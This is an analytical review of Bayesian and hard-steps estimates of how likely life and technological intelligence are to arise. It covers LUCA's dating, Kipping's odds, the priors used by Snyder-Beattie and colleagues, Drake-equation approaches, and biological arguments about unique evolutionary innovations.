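Kipping makes his strongest result conditional on the date from a single molecular-clock study. Molecular clocks are least reliable at the root of a family tree, where errors from all the branches accumulate. In that study, *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, Moody and his co-authors reduced the problem by using five pairs of genes that had already split from a common ancestral gene before LUCA lived. Both copies in each pair went through the same later history, so the researchers could apply each fossil date twice. Two versions of the clock dated LUCA to 4.09 to 4.32 Gya and 4.18 to 4.33 Gya.

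Some earlier researchers had assumed that LUCA could not be older than the Late Heavy Bombardment, a supposed burst of impacts 3.7 to 3.9 Gya. Moody and his co-authors dropped this limit because the evidence for the burst comes from the Moon and its interpretation is disputed. They allowed LUCA any age between 2.95 Gya, the date of chemical traces of oxygen-producing microbes in South Africa, and 4.51 Gya, when the Moon formed. There are no undisputed fossils from the first billion years of that range, so the clock's dates for that period are extrapolations.

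Teng and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring ancestral age and metabolic traits*, consider the new estimate the most precise so far, where previous ones ranged from 3.4 to 4.5 billion years ago, but they note that early fossils and chemical traces are scarce and ambiguous. The study also used few genes, and some of them may have jumped between lineages, though the method requires genes that passed only from parent to offspring.

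These doubts affect Kipping's odds, which fall to 8.4 to 1 at 4.09 Gya, the young end of the published range. Moody and his co-authors also give a wider composite range that reaches down to 3.94 Gya, where the odds would be 5.7 to 1. If we trust only undoubted fossils, the odds return to 2.8 to 1.

According to Quanta Magazine, Aaron Goldman, who studies early molecular evolution at Oberlin College, sees an apparent conflict between the study's conclusions that LUCA was complex and that it lived so early. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) also calls the combination perplexing. If evolution needed more than 0.2 Gyr to build a cell with some 2,600 proteins, either the date is too old or life did not begin in Earth's oceans. But if it needed only 0.1 Gyr, life began 0.1 Gyr after the oceans formed, and Kipping's odds double to about 25 to 1. Nobody knows how fast the earliest evolution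 was, so LUCA's complexity is not yet clear evidence for or against an easy origin.

### Life from elsewhere

Early evolution would have had more time if life began on another planet. Loeb (2024), in *Early Appearance of LUCA on Earth as a Result of Panspermia*, suggested that a rock carried LUCA to Earth from Mars, which is smaller and cooled faster. This would weaken Kipping's case only slightly. He calculates that Mars could have had oceans by 4.50 Gya, which lengthens the possible wait for life to 0.3 Gyr. The odds would then be 9 to 1 if Earth has 0.9 Gyr left, or 10.5 to 1 if it has 1.8 Gyr.

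An origin around another star would do more to weaken the argument from life's early start, because the date of the earliest life on Earth would then show only when life arrived, not how easily it begins. Kipping estimates that an object from interstellar space hits Earth about once every 200 million years. LUCA appeared within about that time, so nearly all such objects would have to carry living organisms, which he considers implausible.

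We would learn far more from a second, independent origin of life than from a better date for the first. We had to find ourselves on a planet with life, but our existence didn't require life on nearby planets. Spiegel and Turner calculated the effect of finding that life had also begun separately on Mars. For slow rates, the likelihood would fall in proportion to the rate instead of levelling off, so a rate a million times slower would have a millionth of the likelihood. The discovery would also help if the rate differs between planets. In that case, planets with unusually high rates will have more than their share of observers, and Earth's rate may be well above average.

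### The wait after life began

If life starts easily, microbes would be common on suitable planets, but the later steps would not be faster. Intelligence appeared 4.4 Gyr after the first oceans, regardless of when the first cell formed. If life began by 4.2 Gya instead of 3.5 Gya, the interval from life to technology is at least 4.2 Gyr instead of 3.5 Gyr.

On the hard-steps model, this slightly raises the number of hard steps after life. If the origin of life was easy, the hard steps all happened since life began, so we can again estimate their number by dividing the time elapsed by the time left. With 0.9 Gyr left, a start at 3.5 Gya implies 3.9 later steps, and a start at 4.2 Gya implies 4.7. Lineweaver and Davis accepted in 2002 that their argument was compatible with Carter's, and that life might be common while intelligence was rare. Kipping's 2020 analysis also gives weak support to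 intelligence being rare, and stronger support to a fast origin of life.

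## Competing estimates of how probable intelligence is

Published estimates of the chance that intelligence arises on a suitable planet differ by more than twenty orders of magnitude, and authors who start from the same dates can reach very different results. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that we may be the only civilisation in the observable universe, while Kipping finds odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare. Most of this gap comes from what each author assumed about the rates before looking at the dates.

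### Four waits and a flat likelihood

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model four transitions that had to happen before we could exist: the origin of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction, and human language and intelligence. Biologists do not know how often any of them would happen elsewhere. In the main version of the data, Earth becomes habitable 4.2 Gya, life appears 3.8 Gya, eukaryotes 1.8 Gya, sex 1.2 Gya and intelligence today. The four waits are therefore 0.4, 2.0, 0.6 and 1.2 Gyr. Earth stays habitable for complex life for another 1 Gyr, so the total habitable window T is 5.2 Gyr.

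Each wait t has its own unknown mean τ. We get the likelihood of the whole history by multiplying the densities of the waits, (1/τ)e^(−t/τ), and dividing by the chance that all n transitions happen within T, as we did for a single step.

Suppose every mean is far longer than the window. Each exponential is then almost 1, and the product of the densities is 1/(τ₁ × … × τₙ). By the power law for hard steps, the chance of finishing in time is T^n/(n! × τ₁ × … × τₙ). When we divide the first by the second, all the means cancel and leave

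n!/T^n

For four transitions and a window of 5.2 Gyr, the likelihood is 0.033 whether the mean transition times are a trillion years or a trillion times that. It levels off as the means grow, although we might have expected it to fall to zero.

The dates are therefore very weak evidence against extreme rarity. If each mean wait equals the wait on Earth, 73% of planets like ours would produce intelligence in time, and the likelihood is 0.044. Earth's history favours this hypothesis over arbitrarily long means by only 1.3 to 1. The ratio rises to 2.2 to 1 if the biosphere has another 1.86 Gyr, the longest recent estimate, from Graham and colleagues.

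### What the dates add to the prior

The likelihood is so flat that the results depend mostly on the prior. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give each mean time a log-uniform prior from 10^−14 to 10^10 Gyr. The table shows the probability, before and after updating on the dates, that the rates give intelligence more than a certain chance of arising within the window. The two smaller thresholds correspond roughly to one civilisation per galaxy and one per observable universe.

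| Transitions | Chance above 1%: before → after | Above 10^−12: before → after | Above 10^−24: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (life, intelligence) | 0.42 → 0.026 | 0.66 → 0.25 | 0.94 → 0.68 |
| Three (adding eukaryotes) | 0.27 → 0.0022 | 0.51 → 0.059 | 0.84 → 0.30 |
| Four (adding sex) | 0.18 → 0.0003 | 0.39 → 0.014 | 0.71 → 0.11 |

With four transitions, 89% of the final weight is on chances below 10^−24.

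In the two-transition case, the drop occurs because Earth's dates rule out very short mean waiting times but not long ones. The case can be drawn as a square with the order of magnitude of one mean along each side. The prior covers 24 orders of magnitude, so the square has 576 cells of equal weight. Intelligence has more than a 1% chance only if both means are below about 500 Gyr, a region of nearly 17 cells on each side, or 48% of the square. Most of those cells contain absurdly short means, such as an hour for the origin of life. The dates rule these out because a process with so short a mean would not have taken hundreds of millions of years on Earth. The remaining weight equals about 120 cells, of which eight or nine, or about 7%, give intelligence more than a 1% chance.

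The dates rule out the fast rates, and the probability assigned to them shifts to the slow ones. This is legitimate Bayesian reasoning, but the size of the shift depends on how many slow cells the square had to begin with.

The published numbers also don't match the stated prior. They are 42% and 2.6%, but the prior gives 48% and 7%. Another entry is impossible under that prior. If neither mean can exceed 10^10 Gyr, the chance of completing two transitions in 5.2 Gyr can't be lower than about 10^−19, yet the paper puts 6% of the prior weight below 10^−24. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apparently used a wider prior than the one they describe. The general conclusion still holds, since 7% is small, but the exact figures are unreliable.

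The estimate also depends on how many transitions are assumed to be necessary. Going from two to four lowers the prior probability that the chance of intelligence is above 1% from 0.42 to 0.18, because the prior for each added transition has a long tail of very slow rates. Someone who assumed ten necessary transitions and gave each the same prior would be almost certain that intelligence is rare before considering any dates. Each transition on the list therefore needs a biological justification. The case for including sexual reproduction is weak because it may be as old as eukaryotes, in which case it needed no separate wait.

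### Where to stop the prior

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their upper limit of 10^10 Gyr on mean transition times is arbitrary, and they calculate how low it would have to be to change their result. For even 10% of the probability weight to fall on a chance of intelligence above 10%, they report, the limit could be no higher than about 40 Gyr with three transitions, or about 16 Gyr with four. They consider such limits unrealistically strict, given how little anyone knows about the processes involved.

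These limits look too low for the model as the paper describes it. With a limit of 40 Gyr, the dates still allow means such as 1.4, 7 and 7.6 Gyr, which are near the middle of the permitted range and already give a 10% chance. About 40% of the weight would then lie above a 10% chance, and reducing that share to 10% requires a limit of several hundred Gyr. An optimist can therefore accept a higher limit than the paper suggests, though several hundred Gyr is still a strong claim about the origin of eukaryotes.

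Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' main example of why a mean time of 10^10 Gyr or longer is plausible is a protein made of 300 amino acids, which could in principle take more than 10^285 different shapes. If such proteins had to find the right shape by trying shapes at random, an ocean full of them would need more than 10^200 times the age of the universe. Real proteins usually fold in seconds, because evolution has favoured sequences whose shape guides them towards the right fold. Before life there was no evolution to guide the process, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that the first steps towards life might have been a blind search. They suggest that language could likewise have needed a particular combination of gene variants, none of which was useful alone.

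The illustration supports keeping very long means in the prior. It also shows how badly a count of combinations can mislead, since the count is wrong by more than 200 orders of magnitude for the one process in the example that we can time. Chemists would have to show that no guidance existed before we could infer anything about life's origin from the number.

### What would overturn the result

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that even 3-billion-year-old eukaryote fossils would not rule out mean waits of more than 1,000 Gyr. A transition has to happen extremely quickly to be strong evidence against a very slow rate. In the four-transition model, a wait of 0.4 Gyr for life favours the best-fitting rate over the slowest ones by only about 1.5 to 1 if the other three transitions are slow. Evidence of life within 5 million years of the first habitable conditions would raise that ratio to nearly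 100 to 1. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that this would show the origin of life is not extremely rare, but it would not change the estimates for the other three transitions.

Allowing for uncertainty in the dates makes more difference. The main calculation treats each date as exact, although life may have begun at almost any time before its first traces. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also ran a model with only two transitions, letting the origin of life take between 0 and 0.9 Gyr and eukaryotes between 0.8 and 2.8 Gyr. This model assigns a 16% probability to a chance above 1%, compared with 4% when the dates are exact.

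A second independent occurrence of any transition would be much stronger evidence than any date, because it would remove the flat tail of the likelihood. A separate origin of life on Mars would do this for the first step. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues leave out multicellular life, which has evolved more than 40 times. Their result would also fail if Earth stayed habitable for much longer than climate modellers now expect.

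Laboratory work could also count against the model, which implies that some puzzles about life's origin can be explained only by extraordinary luck. One is Eigen's paradox, which asks how systems for correcting copying errors evolved before any such systems existed. If chemists found an easy route, that would rule out most of the slow rates in the prior for that transition.

The remaining way to avoid the result is to change the model. In the same paper, rerunning the analysis with late oxygen weakens the result, and rerunning it with the Self-Indication Assumption reverses it. Any rival model has to explain, without rare accidents, why several transitions each took hundreds of millions of years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think chance is the simplest explanation. They may be right, but chance would also affect the timing of steps that are merely slow, which most suitable planets would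 complete. The long waits are evidence that the transitions are slow, but the conclusion that they are astronomically rare comes only from the prior.

Strictly, all these figures apply only to reruns of Earth's history. According to a letter in the review Inference replying to Charles Lineweaver's critique, Lineweaver seems to accept the low chance for Earth and objects only to extending it to other planets. That is a large concession, because the low chance for Earth comes largely from the prior.

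### Kipping's three to two

Kipping's 2020 analysis uses the same kind of likelihood, with two events instead of four. When both events are slow, his likelihood also levels off, at 2/T² multiplied by a factor that accounts for the uncertain date of life's origin. Yet he describes the evidence for rare intelligence as weak.

Kipping compared extremely slow evolution of intelligence with the average over all possible rates, slow ones included. This is a milder test than comparing slow with very fast evolution, which would give a useless, infinite ratio because intelligence took more than 3 Gyr to evolve on Earth and a very fast rate therefore has a likelihood of zero. His Bayes factors run from 1.42 to 1.64, depending on the prior and the date of the earliest life, and he rounds them to odds of 3 to 2. They measure how much better extreme slowness explains the timing on Earth than the average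 over all rates does, not the odds that intelligence is rare on other planets.

The larger reason is the prior. Kipping objected to log-uniform priors on rates because the answer depends on where someone chooses to cut them off. He preferred a prior on f, the share of reruns in which the event would happen within the window. His main choice, the Jeffreys prior, is proportional to 1/√(f(1 − f)). It favours values near 0 and 1 over those between, treats success and failure alike, and needs no arbitrary limits.

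The Jeffreys prior, however, strongly favors larger values of f. It gives a 6% probability that f is below 1%, and a probability of less than one in a million that f is below 10^−12. A Bayes factor of 1.6 raises the first figure to about 10% and leaves the second at around one in a million. The prior that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for two transitions puts 58% of the probability below 1% and 34% below 10^−12.

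| Weight on a chance of intelligence | Kipping, before → after | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, two transitions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 6% → 10% | 58% → 97% |
| Below 10^−12 | About 0.00006% → 0.0001% | 34% → 75% |

The comparison is a little rough, because Kipping's f covers intelligence alone while the other column covers life and intelligence together, but that difference can't explain a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude in the last row.

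Neither prior is neutral. Kipping's gives almost no probability in advance to a one-in-a-trillion chance, the same fault Brendon Brewer found in the uniform prior for life's origin. The log-uniform prior makes such a chance quite likely in advance, and more likely the further its limit extends. If chemistry and evolution might have to search through huge numbers of combinations, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues have the better case on this point. But then the belief that intelligence is rare rests mainly on that view of biology, and our late arrival only rules out very fast rates.

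### Estimates that ignore the dates

In *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, Frank and Sullivan (2015) asked how improbable a technological species would have to be for ours to be the only one that has ever existed. Astronomers now estimate that the observable universe has about 2 × 10^22 stars and about one habitable-zone planet for every five stars, which makes 4 × 10^21 planets. Frank and Sullivan set the expected number of technological species at 0.01, so that only one in a hundred reruns of cosmic history would contain any. Dividing 0.01 by the number of planets gives a chance of 2.5 × 10^−24 per planet.

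They call this value a "pessimism line" and say that we can be assured of not being the only case if the chance per planet is above it. That goes too far, because at the line itself the other planets would together have only a 1% chance of producing another species. For a 99% chance, the expected number of other species would have to be 4.6, which requires a chance per planet of about 10^−21, several hundred times higher than the line. In the Galaxy, which has 6 × 10^10 planets in habitable zones, the chance per planet would have to be about 1.7 × 10^−11 for one species to be expected.

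Frank and Sullivan calculate a threshold but don't estimate which side of it we are on, because they treat the biological probability as unknown. A process that needs 80 independent coin tosses to all come up heads falls below the threshold of 10^−24, so the threshold is less reassuring than its small size suggests. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made their calculation partly in reply, and most of the probability in their four-transition model falls on the pessimistic side.

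At the opposite extreme, Bertolami (2025), in *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, puts the main biological factors between 0.1 and 1, arguing that each stage depends on the one before, as complex life depends on simple life. But a stage can depend on an earlier one and still be unlikely to follow it, just as winning a lottery requires a ticket but remains very unlikely for someone who has one.

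In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord gave each factor in the Drake equation a probability distribution instead of a single value. Combining these distributions gave a 52% probability that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe. Both figures rise when the absence of any detected signal is counted as evidence. Two of the three researchers later worked on the four-transition model.

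We can nearly reproduce the 38% by hand. Most of the factors have log-uniform ranges, such as 1 to 100 new stars a year, a chance of 0.001 to 1 that life leads to intelligence, and a lifetime of 100 to 10 billion years for a detectable civilisation. If life began on every suitable planet and every other factor were at the middle of its range, the Galaxy would contain about 3,000 civilisations at a time and the observable universe about 2 × 10^14. We would then expect to be alone only if life begins on fewer than about one suitable planet in 10^14. The distribution for the origin of life centres on one event per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. That threshold is therefore only 0.29 standard deviations below the centre, and the probability of a value at or below it is 39%.

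That one spread determines the answer. Baak and Snoek repeated the calculation and got 26% instead of 38%. A spread of 22 orders of magnitude would give 26%, and reading "50" in natural logarithms instead of powers of ten results in that same spread.

This model assumes that intelligence evolves on at least one in a thousand planets with life, so if we are alone, it is because life rarely begins. Kipping's analysis instead favors an easy origin of life and perhaps a difficult path to intelligence. The 38% figure therefore doesn't independently support the idea that intelligence rarely evolves once life exists.

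### If one civilisation is expected

Baak and Snoek estimate a 42% chance that the observable universe contains another active civilisation, given that ours exists. They assume that the expected number of civilisations is 1. When there are very many planets, each with a very small chance of producing a civilisation, the number of civilisations follows the Poisson distribution. The chance of none is then e^(−1), or 36.8%, and the chance of exactly one is also 36.8%, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. Because we know there is at least one, which had a probability of 63.2%, the chance of another is 26.4 divided by 63.2, or 42%.

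For any expected number μ, the chance of a second civilisation is

1 − μ/(e^μ − 1)

The probability is 2.5% if μ is 0.051, the lower limit that Baak and Snoek derived from our existence, and 92.5% if μ is 4. The arithmetic is correct, but the 42% figure is only as reliable as the assumption that μ is 1.

They defend that value, μ = 1, as a conservative baseline, on the ground that someone who sees one event should expect about one. This would be the best estimate if we had counted every civilisation in the observable universe, found exactly one, and could also have found none. But we have not counted them, and we could not have found none, because we had to exist to ask the question. If we know only that there is at least one, the likelihood is 1 − e^(−μ), which keeps rising with μ and is therefore higher for any larger value than for 1. If we knew that there was exactly one, and allowed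 for the fact that there had to be at least one, the likelihood would be highest as μ approaches zero.

Brewer and colleagues derive the same likelihood more carefully, and an expected number of 1 is only the point where their curve begins to level off. Our existence is about as likely in a universe with five expected civilisations as in one with a million.

It is also unclear which planets to count. Baak and Snoek use the observable universe, which they call the most general choice. But its edge is set by how far light has had time to travel to us, and space probably continues beyond it. If the whole universe is vastly larger, it could still contain observers even if the expected number of civilisations in a region the size of ours were 10^−50. Nearly all of those observers would be alone in the region they can see. Our existence would then be no surprise, and the limit of 0.051 would not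 apply to our region.

The size of the universe also affects the result of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who treat our existence as no evidence about the chance that intelligence arises on a given planet. If the observable universe were all there is, a chance below 10^−24 would make it very unlikely that anyone existed, so they would have to remove most of the probability they assign to values that low. They could keep it if the universe were much larger.

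Even with μ fixed at 1, the 42% depends on how we describe what we know. We get that figure by taking as given only that at least one planet somewhere succeeded. If we instead take as given that Earth succeeded, the other planets keep their original chances, and the probability that at least one of them has a civilisation is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. Which description is right depends on how observers should count themselves, which philosophers dispute.

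Baak and Snoek also applied their lower limit to the ranges from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. In their version, the share of the distribution with fewer than one expected civilisation falls from 26% to 2.4% for the observable universe, and from 48% to 32% for the Galaxy. The drop for the observable universe is so large because the limit removes nearly all of the tail in which life almost never begins. The limit relies on counting only planets inside the observable universe, so the tail would return in a larger universe.

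The estimates answer somewhat different questions, but in each of them one assumption largely fixes the answer.

| Estimate | Inputs | Result | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Dates of four transitions, time left on Earth | 99.97% of the weight on a chance below 1% per planet | Log-uniform priors that extend to enormous mean waits |
| Kipping | Dates of life and of intelligence, time left on Earth | 3 to 2 for slow intelligence over the average of all rates | A prior on the success share that nearly excludes minute values |
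| Frank and Sullivan | Counts of stars and planets | We are probably alone in cosmic history if the chance per planet is below 2.5 × 10^−24 | None about biology, so no estimate of the chance |
| Bertolami | Drake equation | Biological factors of at least one in ten | That a stage is probable once the stage before it has happened |
| *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* | Ranges for every Drake factor | 38% that we are alone in the observable universe | A spread of 50 orders of magnitude for the origin of life |
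| Baak and Snoek | Our existence, Poisson statistics | 42% for another civilisation in the observable universe | That exactly one civilisation is expected there |

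## Whether events that happened once are improbable

The dates of the major steps in evolution rule out very fast rates, but they hardly distinguish slow rates from astronomically slow ones. How often each step occurred is separate evidence. Eyes that form images have evolved perhaps 40 times, and nobody considers them a hard step. Complex cells with nuclei seem to have evolved only once. The cell biologist Christian de Duve called such innovations *evolutionary singularities*, and biologists have generally considered them improbable.

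Mills and colleagues summarise three criteria for a hard step that John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed in their 1986 book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. The step must have happened only once in the history of life, it must involve many genes, and intelligence must depend on it. The condition about genes is meant to exclude traits that seem to have arisen only once because all but one of the lineages that acquired them later lost them. Barrow and Tipler argued that a trait built by many genes would leave traces in a lineage's descendants even after it was lost.

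Each of the five most popular candidates (life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and humans) corresponds to a single branch of the tree of life, so all five appear to meet the criteria. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis arose outside our ancestry, in cyanobacteria, but we depend on the oxygen.

### What one occurrence is worth

If the origin of eukaryotes was a random event with a constant rate, and could have happened again at any time in the 1.8 Gyr since, then a mean wait of 0.5 Gyr would give only a 2.7% chance of no second origin. The chance would be 71% with a mean wait of 5.3 Gyr, the length of Earth's whole habitable window, and practically 100% with a mean wait of a trillion Gyr. The lack of a second origin is therefore good evidence against a fast rate. But it is only weak evidence, by a ratio of 1.4 to 1, that the step is almost impossible rather than one with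 a fair chance of happening on any suitable planet.

A repeat would be far more informative because our existence did not require one, and the same is true for the origin of life. If the mean wait were a trillion Gyr, the chance of a second origin within 1.8 Gyr would be about two in a trillion, so finding one would all but rule out so long a wait. This is why Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts only steps that occurred once as candidates.

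Even so, a step that happened twice could be hard. One repeat in 1.8 billion years is compatible with an average wait of up to about 70 billion years, if we rule out only waits that would make a repeat that soon less than 2.5% likely. With an average wait of 70 billion years, about one planet in fourteen would complete the step within 5.3 billion years.

These calculations assume that a second origin was possible and that we would know if it had happened. Neither is certain.

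### Origins that left no trace

In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij compared 23 supposedly unique innovations, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. Live Science reported that most of the unique ones, though not human language, were more than half a billion years old. Many of the repeated ones were much younger. Vermeij concluded that the oldest innovations may look unique because evidence of their other origins has disappeared. A small group with the same innovation can die out and leave no fossils. Two related lineages can also evolve the same innovation at about the same time, and later mutations can erase the genetic differences that would show it arose twice.

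Groups with few species are common. Vermeij looked at groups that had each fairly recently evolved an innovation that arose more than once, such as the labral tooth, which some marine snails use to attack prey. Between half and three quarters of the groups with a fossil record contained five species or fewer.

The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how easily a second origin could vanish. The plastids of plants and algae descend from a cyanobacterium that a single-celled ancestor captured more than 1.03 Gya. Biologists widely treated that capture as unique, and plastids are on one of Lingam and Loeb's lists of hard steps. But *Paulinella*'s ancestors captured a different cyanobacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. The amoeba now supplies it with proteins from genes in the amoeba's own nucleus, a hallmark of a true organelle, and some biologists accept it as a plastid in the making.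 Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, while the older capture led to more than 500,000 species of land plants alone. Mills and colleagues point out that if the three had lived and died out in the Precambrian, more than 0.54 Gya, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised a second capture.

Barrow and Tipler's condition about genes doesn't help here, because an extinct lineage has no descendants in which a complex trait might leave traces. David Raup and James Valentine estimated in 1983 that life could have begun at least ten times, with only one line surviving. If nine in ten new lines die out, ten origins will leave exactly one survivor about 39% of the time and no survivors about 35% of the time. Given that at least one line survived, the chance that only one did is about 60%.

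The age of the unique innovations may have another explanation. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks Has Declined* describes a later study in which Vermeij and Tracy Thomson dated the first appearance of 96 traits in molluscs. Of these, 46 arose in the group's first 96 million years, and the other 50 arose over the next 444 million. Lost fossils can't easily explain this early burst, since they would tend to hide old traits. If new groups produce most of their novelties early, unique innovations would tend to be old even if no evidence had disappeared.

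### First arrivals and latecomers

Once a trait has evolved, its success may also prevent it from evolving again. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff, 2026) models this for phototrophy, the use of light as a source of energy. Phototrophy has evolved exactly twice, once using chlorophyll and once using retinal, a pigment related to the one in our eyes. Both systems store energy by moving protons across a membrane. The chlorophyll system is large and typically moves two to four protons for each particle of light it absorbs. The retinal system is a single small protein that moves only one, but it produces more energy for its size in bright light.

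Burnetti and colleagues calculated how much energy each system would yield per unit of protein and per unit of light. Chlorophyll yields more on both measures below about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, less than a tenth of full sunlight, and retinal yields more on both above that level. The crossover is close to the light level at which retinal becomes unusually common in the ocean, which supports the model. Even if a third system were easy to evolve, it would start out inefficient and be outcompeted by one of the other two at every light level.

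The same reasoning seems to imply that the first system should have blocked the second. Burnetti and colleagues answer that retinal probably came first but cannot power the conversion of carbon dioxide into living matter. Even a crude chlorophyll system could do that, so it could improve in its own niche.

The study shows why we can't infer from the absence of a third kind of phototrophy that phototrophy is difficult to evolve. It does not show that the oxygen-producing form, which is the relevant candidate for a hard step, is easy to evolve. That form needs two linked chlorophyll systems and a unique catalyst for splitting water, and it has no known second origin. Tim Lenton and Andrew Watson have suggested that the first cyanobacteria outcompeted potential rivals before the rivals could evolve the necessary chemistry, but nobody has modelled that competition in the same way.

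A success can also destroy the conditions that made it possible. Dirk Schulze-Makuch and William Bains call this "pulling up the ladder", and give the origin of life as an example. Life began when the air had no oxygen. Some of its descendants then filled the air with oxygen, which would break down the chemicals life needed to start again. Oxygen can explain only part of why life did not start again, because it did not accumulate until 2.4 Gya, at least 1.1 Gyr after life began, and oxygen-free places such as marine sediments still exist. The earlier period requires something like Charles Darwin's suggestion that living things would have "instantly devoured or absorbed" the ingredients of new life.

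Mills and colleagues collected explanations of this kind for all five candidates.

| Candidate | How it could look unique without being improbable |
|---|---|
| Origin of life | Other lines died out, or existing life and the oxygen it produced prevented new ones |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | Cyanobacteria outcompeted rivals at an early stage |
| Eukaryotes | Other mergers of microbes produced similar cells that died out, and some puzzling fossils may belong to them |
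| Animals | Similar organisms died out, or animals filled the available niches |
| Humans | Our species displaced close relatives such as the Neanderthals |

Most of these explanations have little direct evidence. Austin Booth and Ford Doolittle suggested that other near-eukaryotes once existed, but they called the idea that our own lineage drove them to extinction "ecologically naive". A truly improbable step would leave the same record as one that was blocked from happening again, and Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. But their explanations weaken the inference from a step's uniqueness to its improbability. If the first eukaryotes prevented any others from evolving, the lack of a second origin in the past 1.8 Gyr is not evidence against eukaryotes evolving at a fast rate.

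### Steps that did recur

The case that a step was easy is stronger when it happened more than once. Simple multicellular life has evolved many times, and complex forms have evolved in at least four lineages besides animals, including land plants and fungi. Watson therefore rejects complex multicellularity as a hard step. Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), in *The Cosmic Zoo*, go further and conclude that most key innovations can occur readily once life exists.

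Animals may still be a special case. They have far more types of cell than plants or algae, and their cells can swallow other cells, which the walled cells of plants and fungi cannot do. The other origins count as repeats of the relevant step if a descendant of kelp or mushrooms could have become intelligent enough to build a radio, but if only something like an animal could, the step has happened once.

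Lineweaver objects in *Paleontological Tests* that repeated adaptations on Earth did not evolve independently. The lineages that evolved eyes had shared the same ancestors for about 3.5 of the past 4 billion years, and they inherited the same light-sensitive proteins and much of the same genetic machinery. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* offers some support, citing a survey which found that the longer ago species separated, the less likely they are to evolve the same adaptation through the same genes. Quanta Magazine's *Mollusk Eyes Reveal How Future Evolution Depends on the Past* (2024) describes how a fork in the history of chitons, a group of armoured molluscs, determined the later evolution of their visual systems.

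Lineweaver is right that 40 origins of eyes on Earth are not equivalent to eyes evolving on 40 planets, because the lineages on Earth share a history. But the hard-steps model needs only the rate of each step once the earlier ones have happened, so that shared history is part of the starting conditions. If animals with light-sensitive proteins readily evolve eyes, eyes are not a hard step. Any great improbability must lie earlier, in the origin of the proteins or of the animals.

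### Whether intelligence converges

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has documented many cases of *convergence*, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Flight evolved in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and both marsupials and placental mammals produced sabre-toothed predators. He and others expect intelligence to follow the same pattern. Frank Drake, who made the first radio search for other civilisations, thought the fossil record showed a steady increase in brain size across all kinds of animals.

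Crows and octopuses both use tools. Mills and colleagues cite a comparative study by Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke, who found no higher mental ability in humans without a precursor in other species. Octopuses are the most telling case because their last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny marine worm with little intelligence. Advanced problem-solving therefore can't be astronomically improbable once there are animals with nervous systems. However, no crow or octopus has developed technology that accumulates over generations, which the search for signals depends on.

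Lineweaver thinks that the apparent trend towards larger brains comes from looking backwards. We chose to measure relative brain size because ours is extreme, and the ancestors of any extreme species will show a trend towards its most unusual feature. Nose length in the elephant's ancestors over the past 200 million years would show the same sort of trend. Most groups that branched off from our lineage kept roughly the same relative brain size. Dolphins, birds and some other mammals did evolve larger brains, but Lineweaver attributes this to the genetic machinery they share with us. He also defends Mayr's point about bacteria against Sagan's reply, arguing that Mayr meant the bacteria that branched off from our lineage, which have existed for about 3 billion years without producing intelligence.

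The elephant's trunk is a good answer to Drake, because evolution has no more of a general tendency towards intelligence than towards trunks. But intelligence could be common on other planets without such a tendency, since only one lineage per planet has to develop it while the planet is still habitable.

The fact that only one species on Earth has built technology does not show that doing so is improbable. Suppose that, once large-brained animals exist, the mean wait for a technological species is only 100 million years. The chance of a second one appearing within 200,000 years of the first would be 0.2%, so the first species to study the question would almost always find itself alone. The absence of technology in earlier lineages is evidence against a short wait, but it is largely the same evidence as our late arrival, and we should not count it twice.

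### The genetic code and language

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual five steps with two, the genetic code and symbolic language. Carter suggested a similar pair in 1983, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain. Vermeij listed both the code and language among supposedly unique innovations, but he expected language to reappear if history ran again, according to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*.

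Prokopenko and colleagues define an "algorithmic bottleneck" by three features: a code that represents something else, machinery that interprets the code, and a loop through which the code helps to specify or maintain that machinery. In cells, genes encode proteins, some of which form part of the machinery that reads genes. If C is the code and I the interpreter, then I = f(C) and C = g(I), so a working system must satisfy C = g(f(C)). The code and the interpreter are of little use without each other, so it is hard to see how they could have evolved separately. On this account, honeybees fall short of the language threshold. They dance to tell other bees where to find food, but they cannot embed one message in another or build up a store of messages over generations.

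Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to explain why such systems should be rare. One of their models is the Stag Hunt, in which hunters can catch a hare alone but can catch a stag only by cooperating. If a hare is worth 3, and hunting stag yields 4 with a partner's help and nothing without it, then hunting stag is better on average only when more than three quarters of the population does it. Cooperation spreads above that threshold and dies out below it. Similarly, an early code is of little use until enough others share it.

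The threshold in the Stag Hunt is an established result. Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that when a game of signalling and a game of cooperation affect each other, evolution may have to follow a narrow path between states that would push it off course. They do not simulate this process. The claim that the two bottlenecks explain why technological societies are rare is a further conjecture. The researchers also acknowledge that features that seem essential based on the human case may be accidents of Earth's history.

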